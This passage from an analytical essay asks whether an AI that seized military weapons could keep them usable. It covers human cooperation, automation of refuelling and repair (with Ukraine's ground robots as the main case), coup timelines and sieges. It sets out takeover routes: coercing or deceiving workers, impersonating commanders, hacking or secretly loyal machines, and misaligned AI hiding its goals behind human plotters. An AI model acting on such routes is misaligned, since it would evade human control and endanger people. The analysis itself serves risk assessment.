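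Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would need. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions today, but she thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work and people filled the gaps. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. He argued that robots might do 99 per cent of a job, but somebody has to be on site for the rest, and the sites are scattered all over the world. If AI needs copper from a mine in Chile, there has to be a person at that mine. Lee also doubted that people would put up with such a life, or at least hoped they wouldn't. Part of Cotra's reply is that an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people could look for defectors or coerce people into helping.

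Their estimates are for a whole economy that makes its own chips and power stations, and a seized squadron needs much less. One large drone patrol has a ground staff of roughly a hundred. Even if Lee is right, whoever seized the weapons could keep a few of them running for some weeks with a few hundred people and the parts already in storage. His objection applies fully only when those parts run out and somebody has to make new engines.

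Lee's other argument, about unwritten knowledge, matters sooner. He suggested that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Aircraft maintenance is a less extreme case, and a novice taking instructions through an earpiece could start with refuelling, which is much easier than handling live explosives. To handle explosives, the novice would have to learn from a teacher that may never have seen the job done properly.

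### How many people have to refuse?

Sceptics can point out that a force depends on several small groups, any of which can halt it. If nobody will pump fuel, people willing to load missiles can't make up for it. Depots and fuel companies outside the base can also stop deliveries, but this takes effect only as the base's own stocks run down.

Within each group, however, a few people may be enough to keep some aircraft flying. Suppose that a base has five essential groups of 30 people each, and that a small seized force can manage with any three from each group. If *X* is the number in a group who cooperate, the chance that all five groups supply enough people is

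*P* = [Pr(*X* ≥ 3)]⁵

If each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating, *P* is about 7 per cent, but if the chance is 20 per cent, *P* is about 80 per cent. A modest change in willingness, which money or fear might produce, could therefore decide whether the force keeps operating.

People don't decide independently, though, and this can help either side. An armourer who sees the fuel crew walk out is more likely to leave too, and one who sees everybody else at work may assume the orders are genuine. A government that discovers the seizure can tell all five groups at once to stop. If the seizer has cut the base's communications, or can imitate the government convincingly, each worker has to guess whether the orders are genuine.

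Scattered refusals did not stop Islamic State. Giglio's *Meet The Oil Engineer ISIS Wanted To Hire* describes an engineer who had helped run Syria's largest oil field for a rival group. When Islamic State took the field, he fled to Turkey and turned down its offers of cars, weapons and power. Another petroleum engineer drove a bus rather than work for the group. Islamic State seized the property of doctors and engineers who had left, to force them back, and hired others from abroad. It had months to do this and held the territory around its wells. A seizer whose drones need refuelling the same night has no time to recruit replacements if the whole fuel crew leaves together. How long its weapons stay usable therefore depends on how soon people discover the seizure and whether they refuse together, as well as on the machinery.

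## Could automated supply and repair replace those people?

If a seizer's machines could refuel, rearm and repair one another, the seizer would not depend on human crews for this work. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that people outside the seizer's control provide what weapons need, would then be false. Armed forces have automated some of these tasks but have made little progress on the others. The table covers each step in the chain and separates machines in regular use from trials and plans.

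| Step | How far automation has got in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and ordering parts | In use: software that tracks faults and stocks and places orders | Approve purchases, correct wrong records |
| Transport | In use: remotely steered robots for the last few miles to the front. In trials: robots that find their own way | Steer, load and unload |
| Refuelling and recharging | In use: docking stations that recharge small camera drones. In trials: robotic refuelling of aircraft and ships | Refuel almost all military aircraft and vehicles |
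| Loading munitions | In use: autoloaders inside some tanks and guns. Planned: automatic loading of supply robots | Fill the autoloaders, arm aircraft and drones |
| Inspection | In use: built-in sensors. In trials: drones that photograph an aircraft's skin | Look inside, decide whether a fault matters |
| Line repair | In use: robots that tow broken robots back. Proposed: small maintenance robots | Find and fix nearly all faults |
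| Depot overhaul | In use: machines for single jobs, such as stripping paint | Take aircraft apart and rebuild them |
| Making parts | In use: 3D printers and computer-controlled machine tools | Design, finish and fit the parts |

Ordering is the easiest step to automate because it is desk work. Software already orders parts for the F-35. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) describes a Ukrainian system in which units plan the missions of supply robots. Once a mission is verified, the system writes the report and awards the unit points to spend on new equipment. An AI could probably run such systems, and might forecast demand better than the planners of the 1991 Gulf War did, but its orders would be useless unless someone filled them.

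### Supply robots in Ukraine

In combat, armies have automated transport more than any other step of supply and repair. An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land robot, usually a low platform on tracks or wheels that a person steers through its cameras. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Russian FPV drones have made it almost impossible to drive ordinary vehicles near the front, so nearly every Ukrainian brigade now has a UGV unit.

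| Month | UGV missions counted by Ukraine's defence ministry |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,940 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The November figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), and the January to August figures come from its *Robots at work* (2026). The ministry first gave a slightly higher figure for July, 19,969, in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

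Much of the growth in missions came from more units taking part. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. That works out to about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May. These counts cover only successful missions, because units don't log failures. One Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five.

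Most missions are simple supply runs. The robots take ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back, typically in loads of 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most experienced users, monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

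Loads of this size suit a force of small drones much better than an air force. A robot carrying 250 kilograms would need 34 trips to deliver the roughly 8.4 tonnes of fuel that an F-35A holds. Larger robots are arriving, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s VATAG Ground Robot Can Now Travel for Up to 12 Hours* describes one that hauls two tonnes and has a range of 100 kilometres. It would need five trips to deliver the same fuel.

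How long a robot lasts depends on where it works. Near Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine where drones watched almost every road, robots lasted two trips on average, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. Robot Today's *Future Warfare* says a typical supply robot makes seven or eight trips before it breaks down or the enemy hits it. The Lowy Institute mentions one robot that made 18 trips in a month. If the risk is the same on every trip, an average of two trips implies a 50 per cent chance of losing the robot each time, and an average of seven or eight implies about 13 per cent. Even at 13 per cent, only about one robot in 12 would survive 18 trips, so that one was lucky or had an easier route.

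Ukraine's purchases suggest that robots across the whole front last closer to seven or eight trips than two. August's missions would have used up about 3,400 robots at that rate, compared with about 12,600 at two trips each. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, or roughly 3,100 a month, and many of those arrived late.

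An army that loses its robots faster than it can replace them has to go back to using people. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that such losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. But governments trying to stop a seized force could hunt its supply robots in the same way. On a base those governments had not yet attacked, the robots would have paved roads and no enemy drones overhead, so they should last much longer than at Pokrovsk.

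### The people behind each robot

Ground robots keep people out of the most dangerous places, but they still need people to steer, load and repair them. Bidochko finds that each extra drone generally needs another operator, and cites a manufacturer's estimate that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Many of the robots described as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions.

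Steering alone takes a lot of labour. The robot that made 18 trips in a month was moving for 88.5 hours, or nearly five hours a trip. If October's 31,398 missions took as long on average, operators spent about 154,000 hours driving, which would take more than 600 people working eight hours every day that month.

An AI could plausibly take over this job before any other manual part of the chain, but the job is harder than it sounds. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a former US bomb-disposal technician, recalls taking nearly 40 minutes to move a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan because none of its four cameras showed what the tracks were about to hit. Better software might solve that problem, but the robot would still need a communications link unless the software ran on board.

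Batteries are another limit. A Ukrainian army spokesperson quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) said there is never enough battery life. Somebody has to recharge or swap the battery after a trip, and spares are scarce. One manufacturer told Euromaidan Press, in *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, that units find it harder to buy extra batteries than a new robot, because of the permissions they need.

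Repair takes the most skill. An adviser to the defence minister recalls in LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) that when ground robots first appeared, units often had no spare parts and nobody who could repair them. Brigades now set up workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions, according to the Modern War Institute. An officer who founded a UGV school told LB.ua that his field is short of the radio technicians, electronics engineers, mechanics and welders it needs. Another officer estimated that only about ten of Ukraine's roughly 100 brigades make the best use of their robots, mainly those with good workshops.

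The workshops also prepare robots for use. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that they have to modify practically every robot before using it, often by adding cameras or a Starlink terminal. About 200 models are in service, each with its own parts and faults. A seizer that took over a large mixed fleet of supply robots would have to deal with the same variety. Without mechanics, it could use each robot until its first serious fault and then switch to another, so its transport would last for weeks only if it had many spare robots.

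### Refuelling and arming aircraft

The YFQ-44A is a combat jet that flies without a pilot, but people still refuel it. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* (2026) shows an airman refuelling one by hand in July 2026, during an exercise on how quickly the Air Force could deploy and supply such aircraft.

Engineers have shown that a machine can refuel an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Robotic Refueling System Scores Another Test Success* describes an earlier prototype that drove up to a parked aircraft, connected a nozzle and pumped the fuel. A person controlled it remotely, but in principle an AI could have controlled it instead. However, a seizer can use only the equipment it finds at the base, and the Air Force is still buying equipment for human fuel crews. Air Force Materiel Command (2026) reports that Hill Air Force Base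 in Utah was the second base to receive commercial refuelling trucks for its fuels team.

In-flight refuelling is also moving towards automation. Boeing (2025) says its KC-46A tanker has flown demonstrations of autonomous refuelling. The University of Maryland's *Aircraft May Refuel Themselves* (2026) describes a single-camera system that could guide an uncrewed Navy aircraft to a tanker. The system's average error was almost zero at 5 to 17 feet and under ten inches at up to 45 feet. These results are promising, but the system is still research and is not installed on working aircraft.

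Such systems could extend the one flight that a seized drone can make without ground crew, but the drone would still have to return for weapons, and the tanker would have to land and refill. The KC-46A also has a human crew. Aerial refuelling therefore moves much of the manual work to the tanker's base, which may be far away and controlled by someone else. DARPA's trial refuelling of the crewless ship Defiant has the same weakness.

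Small drones that return from their missions are the easiest to look after. Police forces and industrial companies already use docking stations, weatherproof boxes in which a camera drone lands, recharges and takes off again with nobody nearby. Some stations use a robotic arm to swap the battery. A seizer with a network of docking stations could watch a city for a long time. But the stations don't normally handle weapons, and they can't reuse drones that explode on their targets.

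Some armed vehicles have had automatic loaders for decades. The Soviet T-72 tank, which entered service in the 1970s, has a mechanism that loads the gun from a rotating magazine of 22 rounds, so it needs a crew of three instead of four. Someone still has to fill the magazine by hand.

Aircraft are harder to arm than tanks. Ground crew bring a heavy bomb or missile to the aircraft, attach it to the rack, connect it and check it, and the details of these steps vary with the type of weapon and aircraft. Ukraine has not fully automated even the loading of crates onto supply robots. According to Bidochko, the Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists loading and unloading among the routine tasks that should be automated soon.

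### Inspection, repair and spare parts

An AI can use built-in sensors to detect that a pump is losing pressure or an engine is running hot, but sensors are less useful for faults that nobody expected. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) relates a question from an executive who builds uncrewed ships about what happens when a seagull flies into an engine intake. A crew would clean out the remains, inspect the damage and make repairs, but it is less obvious how this would be done on an uncrewed ship.

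Engineers can plan for the seagull by adding a grille or a second engine, much as the Defiant's designers gave it four generators. But they can't plan for everything, and a mechanic's main advantage over a repair machine is the range of problems she can handle. Robots already help with recovery, which is dangerous but is the simplest part of the work. The Insider reports that Ukraine's 93rd Brigade fits ground robots with towing gear and forks to recover broken robots and fallen drones, and that its mechanics take parts from those they can't repair.

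3D printing shortens the wait for some parts. The Modern War Institute describes a Lithuanian repair vehicle, costing about $36,000, that carries two technicians, welding equipment and a 3D printer and can work near the front for two days without outside support. Air Force Materiel Command reports that in August 2026 a US Air Force office that specialises in such problems made a first-of-its-kind part to get a damaged C-17 transport aircraft flying again. Making a part on demand can evidently save an aircraft months of waiting for a supplier.

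How much printing parts would help a seizer depends on which part runs out first. A workshop can print a bracket or a cover, but not a battery cell, a computer chip or a radar module. Ukraine's manufacturers still depend on China for many drone components after years of trying to replace them. If half a fleet is waiting for the same chip, printed brackets will not get those aircraft flying, just as cannibalization fails when every aircraft needs the same pump. A printed part also has to meet its specification, and somebody has to fit it.

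Depots have automated some repetitive jobs. The US Air Force, for example, has used robots with lasers to strip paint from aircraft. Most of an overhaul is less predictable, because workers don't know what they will find until they open the aircraft. In the first months after a seizure, overhaul matters less than any other step, because a fleet can put it off for that long.

### Why armed forces automate slowly

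Steckler's study, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines what slows the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as an example. He identifies eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into working units, and the need for human oversight.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme ran into several of these problems. It was launched in 2023 to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Officials who had worked on it told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame, since the programme had to use the armed services' existing budgets and contracts. Steckler also partly blames weak manufacturing.

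Steckler finds it hard to foresee a near future in which the military does not rely on ordinary service members to monitor, maintain and deploy its autonomous systems. He writes that large drone forces would need a "yet-to-exist logistics tail" to track, store and move batteries and other parts in harsh conditions. In Ukraine, he reports, even the catapults that launch medium-sized drones are scarce and reliably break after about 20 launches.

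Some of these barriers would not hold back an AI that seized a base. It would not need to get budgets approved or persuade officers attached to older equipment, and it could skip the tests that protect soldiers from unreliable machines. But it would find the technical and industrial problems at least as hard as the Pentagon does, because it would have fewer factories and less time. The political and cultural barriers would also have affected what equipment the base had, so if the Air Force had never bought refuelling robots, an AI that seized one of its bases would have none to use.

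The barriers are also likely to weaken in a long war. Steckler expects a fight with an opponent such as China to remove political resistance first and to speed up purchasing and testing, while shortages of components and factories would persist. Evidence from Ukraine supports this view. Monthly missions by its ground robots rose from about 2,900 to more than 31,000 in under a year, and its defence ministry wants robots to take over all front-line supply. The Pentagon committed just over $115 million to ground-robot programmes in 2026. Someone who seized weapons late in a major war would therefore probably find bases more automated than in peacetime.

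### The last 50 people

If machines took over 950 of the 1,000 essential jobs at an air base, the base would be 95 per cent automated, but it would still stop operating if the people in the other 50 jobs left.

How soon the base stops flying depends on which jobs those 50 people did. If they refuelled aircraft, each aircraft is grounded once it lands. If they overhauled engines, flying might continue for months. A base that had automated only refuelling and arming, perhaps a tenth of its jobs, could outlast one that had automated everything else. If one sortie in ten ends in a grounding fault and nobody makes repairs, the first base would still have about half its aircraft after seven sorties each. The second could repair its aircraft but not refuel them, so each would fly only once.

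The share of work that is automated is therefore a poor guide to how long the weapons stay usable. The Modern War Institute reports that robots carry out 80 per cent of supply operations in the 3rd Assault Brigade. The brigade's supplies would still stop within hours if its operators and loaders walked out.

Partial automation still helps a seizer, because it reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. If every job is essential and nobody can stand in for anyone else, the chance that all *n* people stay at work is

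*P* = *p*^*n*

where *p* is the chance that any one of them does. With *p* at 99 per cent, *P* is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 people but about 60 per cent for 50. A real base can manage with some staff missing, and people influence one another, so neither figure is a forecast. But a seizer could plausibly find enough money, lies or threats to keep 50 people at work when it had no chance with 1,000.

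The government can also identify 50 people, warn them and get them out much faster than 1,000. Each of the 50 has more power to stop the base from operating by acting alone.

The kind of work that remains also matters. Cotra notes that in almost fully automated factories today, people do odd jobs such as picking things up and putting them down. If the last 50 jobs at a base were like that, an AI could direct untrained replacements through earpieces, but it would need people with years of experience if those jobs were the hardest repairs, which are also difficult to automate.

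### How much usable time automation could add

The drone base in the earlier invented example used up its 40 missiles in five days but had fuel for 12 days. If driverless vehicles could bring another 160 missiles from a nearby depot, the missiles would last 25 days, but the fuel would still run out on day 12. Usable time would therefore rise from five days to 12, and more missiles would not extend it. This assumes that a person or machine can unload the missiles and fit them to the drones.

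Automation thus tends to change which input limits how long the weapons stay usable. Transport robots can pool several small stocks, which helps until something they can't fetch runs out. Even if repair robots could fix only the easier half of faults, a fleet would last for about twice as many sorties.

The robots are a fleet themselves, and they break down as well. Let *L* be the average number of days a robot works before it develops a fault, and *q* the share of those faults that other robots can repair. With no people to help, the time until half the robots are out of action is roughly

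*T* = *L* ln 2 / (1 − *q*)

For robots that work for a week between faults, the results are as follows:

| Share of robot faults that other robots can fix (*q*) | Time until half the robots are out of action |
|---|---|
| None | 5 days |
| 90 per cent | 7 weeks |
| 95 per cent | 14 weeks |
| 99 per cent | 16 months |

The longer times are optimistic because the calculation leaves out shortages of spare parts and working repair robots. Being able to fix the last few per cent of faults matters much more over long periods than over short ones. With robots that fix 90 per cent of one another's faults, a seizer could hold a base for a month but not for years.

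### Could AI run the whole chain?

A seized force also depends on the computers that run the AI, and these need power stations, a grid and eventually new chips. If the people who run those systems stopped working or died, the AI would need to be what Cotra calls self-sufficient, with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labour.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

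Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Companies already make them in the thousands or tens of thousands, and Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps with bigger knobs on the machines they use.

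Lee puts more weight on reliability and the cost of repair. A human body can work for decades in many conditions. A robot that has to return to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out isn't economical, even if it can do the job. He points to Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he wrote about them six years earlier. They needed no obvious technical breakthrough, and the company has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere.

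Cotra replies that once everyone agrees a robot is good enough, it makes sense to extrapolate the growth in production, as forecasters do with solar panels. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. Ten years from now they would make about 10 million in a year, bringing the total to about 20 million. That would meet Cotra's figure of millions of robots, but not Lee's of 100 million or a billion. Having all 20 million in use would also require the robots to last. If each one worked for only a week and nobody repaired it, making 10 million a year would keep about 200,000 working at any time.

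Recent results give some support to both Cotra and Lee. In November 2025, the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW car factory in South Carolina, over about 1,250 hours of operation. This was useful factory work, as Cotra would expect. The forearm failed more often than any other part, which fits Lee's worry about elbows. The operating time equals about seven months of full-time human work, which is far too short to show that a robot can match a worker's durability.

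Ukraine's ground robots are also evidence for both sides of this question. Their missions quadrupled between January and October 2026, much faster than Lee's experience with delivery robots would suggest, because the army badly needed them and accepted heavy losses. But they are simple machines that depend on people for the parts of the job they can't do. Lee expects most automation to work this way, because specialised machines with a person to fill the gaps are cheaper than a robot that can do everything. If he is right, ordinary commercial pressure will leave AI dependent on people for some supply and repair work for a long time.

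Driverless cars show how long such a gap can persist. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's cars handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Waymo now runs a taxi service with no drivers in the cars, but Steckler notes that it still employs people in the United States and the Philippines to advise the cars remotely when they get into difficulty. An AI could eventually give that advice, so the need for remote advisers may end sooner than the need for people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

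The last major disagreement is about tacit, or unwritten, knowledge. Lee thinks chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and employ people largely because machines go wrong in ways that only experienced staff understand. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge, because high demand for chips makes expanding production very profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

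Ukraine's experience suggests that Lee's problem is real even with much simpler machines. A soldier from the 93rd Brigade told Euromaidan Press that there was no doctrine for using ground robots, only the experience of certain successful units. Good practice also goes out of date in about six months. An AI with access to the army's mission records might learn much of this faster than a new brigade could. Trial and error would be harder in chip production, since each attempt can take months and ruin expensive material.

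Cotra also allows for a route that avoids humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Neither offers a way to measure progress towards such machines, so it is hard to give this route a useful probability.

For the robot route, Cotra wants researchers to map everything needed to make and run AI, count the people at each step and track how the number changes. A similar count for an air base or a missile unit would help assess the weapons argument, and it would be much smaller and easier to make. It would also be more informative about a seizure lasting weeks, because the chips an AI already has should last for years. During those weeks, the AI would need no mines or chip factories, only fuel, munitions and repairs at the bases it held,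 and enough electricity to run its computers.

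## How much time would a seizer need?

Premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that the weapons would fail before the seizer gained anything lasting, depends on what the seizer wants. A few weeks of fuel, munitions and repairs could be more than enough for some purposes but useless for others.

| Aim | How long the weapons must stay usable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One destructive strike | Minutes to hours | Past surprise attacks |
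| Seizing a government | About a day to a week, or longer if officials resist | Coups and failed coups |
| Defending a site while building something there | Minutes to years, depending on what it is | Construction times and sieges |
| Controlling territory | Years | Military occupations |

The number of weapons matters too. If a fleet halves every *T* months, and the seizer needs *m* working aircraft out of an original *N*₀, it has

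*t* = *T* log₂(*N*₀/*m*)

The Afghan Black Hawks lost half their readiness in about a month. If the number of usable aircraft in a fleet of 40 kept halving at that pace, a seizer that needed 20 would have about one month, and one that needed only five would have about three. Without crews to refuel and arm them, most aircraft would be useful only for an aim that takes a single flight.

### A single strike

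On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which it had hidden in trucks and driven close to the runways. The preparations took about 18 months, but each drone flew only once. A seizer planning a similar attack needs weapons that are loaded and ready at the start, but doesn't need them to stay usable afterwards.

How long a strike's effects last depends on how fast the victims can recover. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles stopped about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production in one morning, and the kingdom restored it within weeks. Killing a city's people would be irreversible. But a strike exposes the seizer, so an AI that wanted to survive and gain power would need a plan for what to do afterward.

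### How long coups take

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They admit the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and at least one other dataset requires a month. By their measure, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed because they held power for only three days.

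Other attempts have ended at least as quickly. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes the Tokyo revolt of 1936, and GhanaWeb (2023) gives the size of the unit that tried to overthrow Ghana's military government in 1967. The two most recent cases are covered in *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (Jamiu, 2025) and *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (ABC News, 2026).

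| Failed attempt | Force | Time until defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, February 1936 | More than 1,000 soldiers | Three to four days |
| Accra, April 1967 | A unit of 122 men | Less than a day |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Far stronger than the loyalists' | Three days |
| Cotonou, December 2025 | A small group of soldiers | Hours |
| Niamey, August 2026 | More men than the presidential guard sent against them | About a day |

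None of these accounts cites a shortage of fuel or ammunition as a cause of the defeat. The mutineers in Niger held an air base for several hours, until Russian troops helped loyal forces retake it.

Successful coups can be just as fast. In Ghana in 1966, 600 men left the northern town of Tamale at four in the morning, officially for a test exercise. Exactly 24 hours later they attacked the radio station and the seats of government in Accra, according to a participant's book discussed in The Legon Observer (1967). The resulting junta was still in power when the 122 men tried to remove it 14 months later.

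The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 880 coup attempts, of which 472 (54 per cent) succeeded. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours to find out why some succeed and others fail. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever the other officers will do. Plotters win by convincing the army that they have already won, which is why they often try to seize the radio station.

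A little arithmetic shows why beliefs can matter more than sympathies. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. If it succeeds, she will be better off by *g* for having joined than for having resisted. If it fails, having joined will cost her *c*. She should join if

*p* > *c*/(*g* + *c*)

If *g* and *c* are equal, she joins once she thinks success is more likely than not, whichever side she prefers. If *c* is nine times *g*, perhaps because the plotters would only dismiss her for resisting but the government would shoot her for joining, she has to be 90 per cent sure of success before she joins.

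The stronger side can also lose because of such beliefs. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, the Moscow plotters called off their attack on the parliament because Boris Yeltsin's supporters had convinced them that their own troops would not obey.

Critics think Singh takes this too far. Orbach notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Orbach also notes that the Tokyo rebels seemed to be gaining support until the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's iPhone. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that the 1967 attempt in Ghana, which Singh says nearly succeeded through control of information, collapsed when loyal officers simply arrested the plotters.

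The dispute matters to an AI because control of information would be one of its strengths. It might jam or fake a president's call, but it could not so easily create the loyalty that led officers in Accra to arrest the plotters without waiting to see who was winning. Singh's critics and supporters agree, however, that a coup takes days. Even a fleet that declined as fast as the Afghan Black Hawks would still have about 85 per cent of its working aircraft at the end of the week that a coup needs.

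### Could a partly automated army be enough?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough to take power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, roughly the size of the force that left Tamale in 1966. An army could therefore be dangerous long before it had automated most of its units.

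In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how a minority of the military can seize power. If a tenth of the military storms the important buildings and silences the senior commanders, the rest may hate the new regime but have no safe way to discover that their colleagues hate it too. He thinks 10 per cent could also be enough in an automated force, if those machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

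The Forethought report mainly concerns people who use AI to take power, such as heads of state, generals and the leaders of AI companies. It describes four military routes:

- an official to whom the machines are openly loyal orders them to stage a coup;
- a developer gives them a secret loyalty before the army buys them;
- someone hacks them;
- someone secretly builds a new force.

Of the four routes, hacking is closest to the seizure sceptics have in mind. A misaligned AI could in principle use any of them.

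The report also assumes AI far beyond today's, with robots that can replace soldiers and manual labourers. Such robots would remove much of the supply problem before the coup began. In a partly automated army, the seized units would still need human crews. A plotter with a general's rank could order those crews to work, whereas an AI would have to impersonate the general or find another way to make them obey.

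### How a week of force can become years of power

A ruler who wins a coup takes over the organisation that supplies the weapons. Mechanics return to work, the treasury pays for fuel, and factories deliver parts as before, so the weapons can be kept in use. To gain lasting power, the seizer only needs its weapons to work until the officials and soldiers who run the state accept the new government.

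Some coups never gain that acceptance. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants refused his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down transport and power. Kapp gave up after four days, although no army had attacked his troops. Orbach faults Singh for leaving out this putsch, among other cases, and it counts against Singh's view that civilians seldom affect the outcome.

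Cooperation can also fade later. Davidson tells AXRP about a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because discontent had spread through so much of society. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* suggests that this weakness is general, finding that leaders who arrive by coup tend to have shorter tenures than incumbents who illegally extended their rule. Incumbents already have an organisation that is used to obeying them, which a newcomer must first win over.

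An AI that ruled openly would probably find it much harder than Kapp did to win acceptance. In the calculation above, an officer joins a coup because she expects the new regime to treat her better if she has helped it. If she thinks an AI would discard its helpers as soon as it had robots to replace them, *g* is close to zero, and she won't join even if she is nearly certain that the AI will win. The AI also has no party, region or army faction that already wants it in power. Foreign governments that would tolerate an ordinary junta might see an AI regime as a threat, and outside help can come quickly, as it did when Nigeria and France came to Benin's aid within hours.

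The same calculation is less reassuring about people who stand aside, because each officer may hope that others will take the risk of fighting the machines. A coup also needs far more bystanders than recruits. Norms against coups could weaken too. Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, judges that the norms that developed after the Cold War have eroded and will probably weaken further, though he is writing about coups by soldiers.

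A seizer could avoid most of these problems if nobody knew it was an AI. Forethought considers a case in which human plotters unwittingly use misaligned AI systems that hide their real goals. The coup might well succeed, but the systems would then take power from the plotters. Officials would already have accepted a human ruler and restored the supplies, so the weapons would have full magazines and a paid workforce by the time anyone discovered that an AI was in charge. This is the most plausible way for a short seizure to become a long one, because nobody has to knowingly accept an AI ruler.

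### Defending a site while something is built

A seizer might instead try to hold one place, such as a data centre or a factory, until it no longer needed the seized weapons. How long that takes depends on what it has to do there. An AI that only needed to copy itself elsewhere could send a trillion bytes, a plausible size for a large model, in about 13 minutes over a commercial line running at 10 gigabits a second.

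Physical construction is much slower. The AI company xAI took 122 days to get its first large data centre in Memphis running in 2024, even though it started with an existing factory building. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Both companies had thousands of willing workers and suppliers all over the world. A site under attack would have neither, though it would need them less if it were already highly automated.

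Sieges give some idea of how long a surrounded force can hold out. The French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam fell in 1954 after about eight weeks, and the Ukrainian defenders of Mariupol surrendered in 2022 after about 12. Both received some supplies by air. The American base at Khe Sanh survived a 77-day siege in 1968, largely because aircraft kept supplying it until a relief force broke through. On this evidence, a seizer could hold out long enough for a quick transfer of software but would struggle to do so even for a data centre that took four months to build. To make chips from scratch, it would have to hold out about 15 times as long as Mariupol's defenders did.

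Unlike machines, soldiers under siege need food, water and sleep, but they could clear jammed guns and repair their positions. The attackers' restraint may matter more than either difference. A government might hesitate for months to bomb a site that held hostages or nuclear weapons, and it might not attack at all if it didn't know what was happening inside.

### Holding territory

Controlling a population takes the most weapons and time. Since 2006, American counterinsurgency doctrine has used a rule of thumb of at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that standard, controlling a city of one million takes at least 20,000 soldiers and police, and controlling a country of 50 million takes at least one million. Actual deployments have varied widely.

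| Deployment | Approximate force per 1,000 inhabitants | Length |
|---|---|---|
| United States and allies in Japan, 1945–52 | 5 | Under seven years |
| Britain in Northern Ireland, 1969–2007 | 20 at its height | 38 years |
| NATO in Kosovo, from 1999 | Over 20 at the start | More than 25 years |
| United States and allies in Iraq, 2003–11 | 6 | Nearly nine years |

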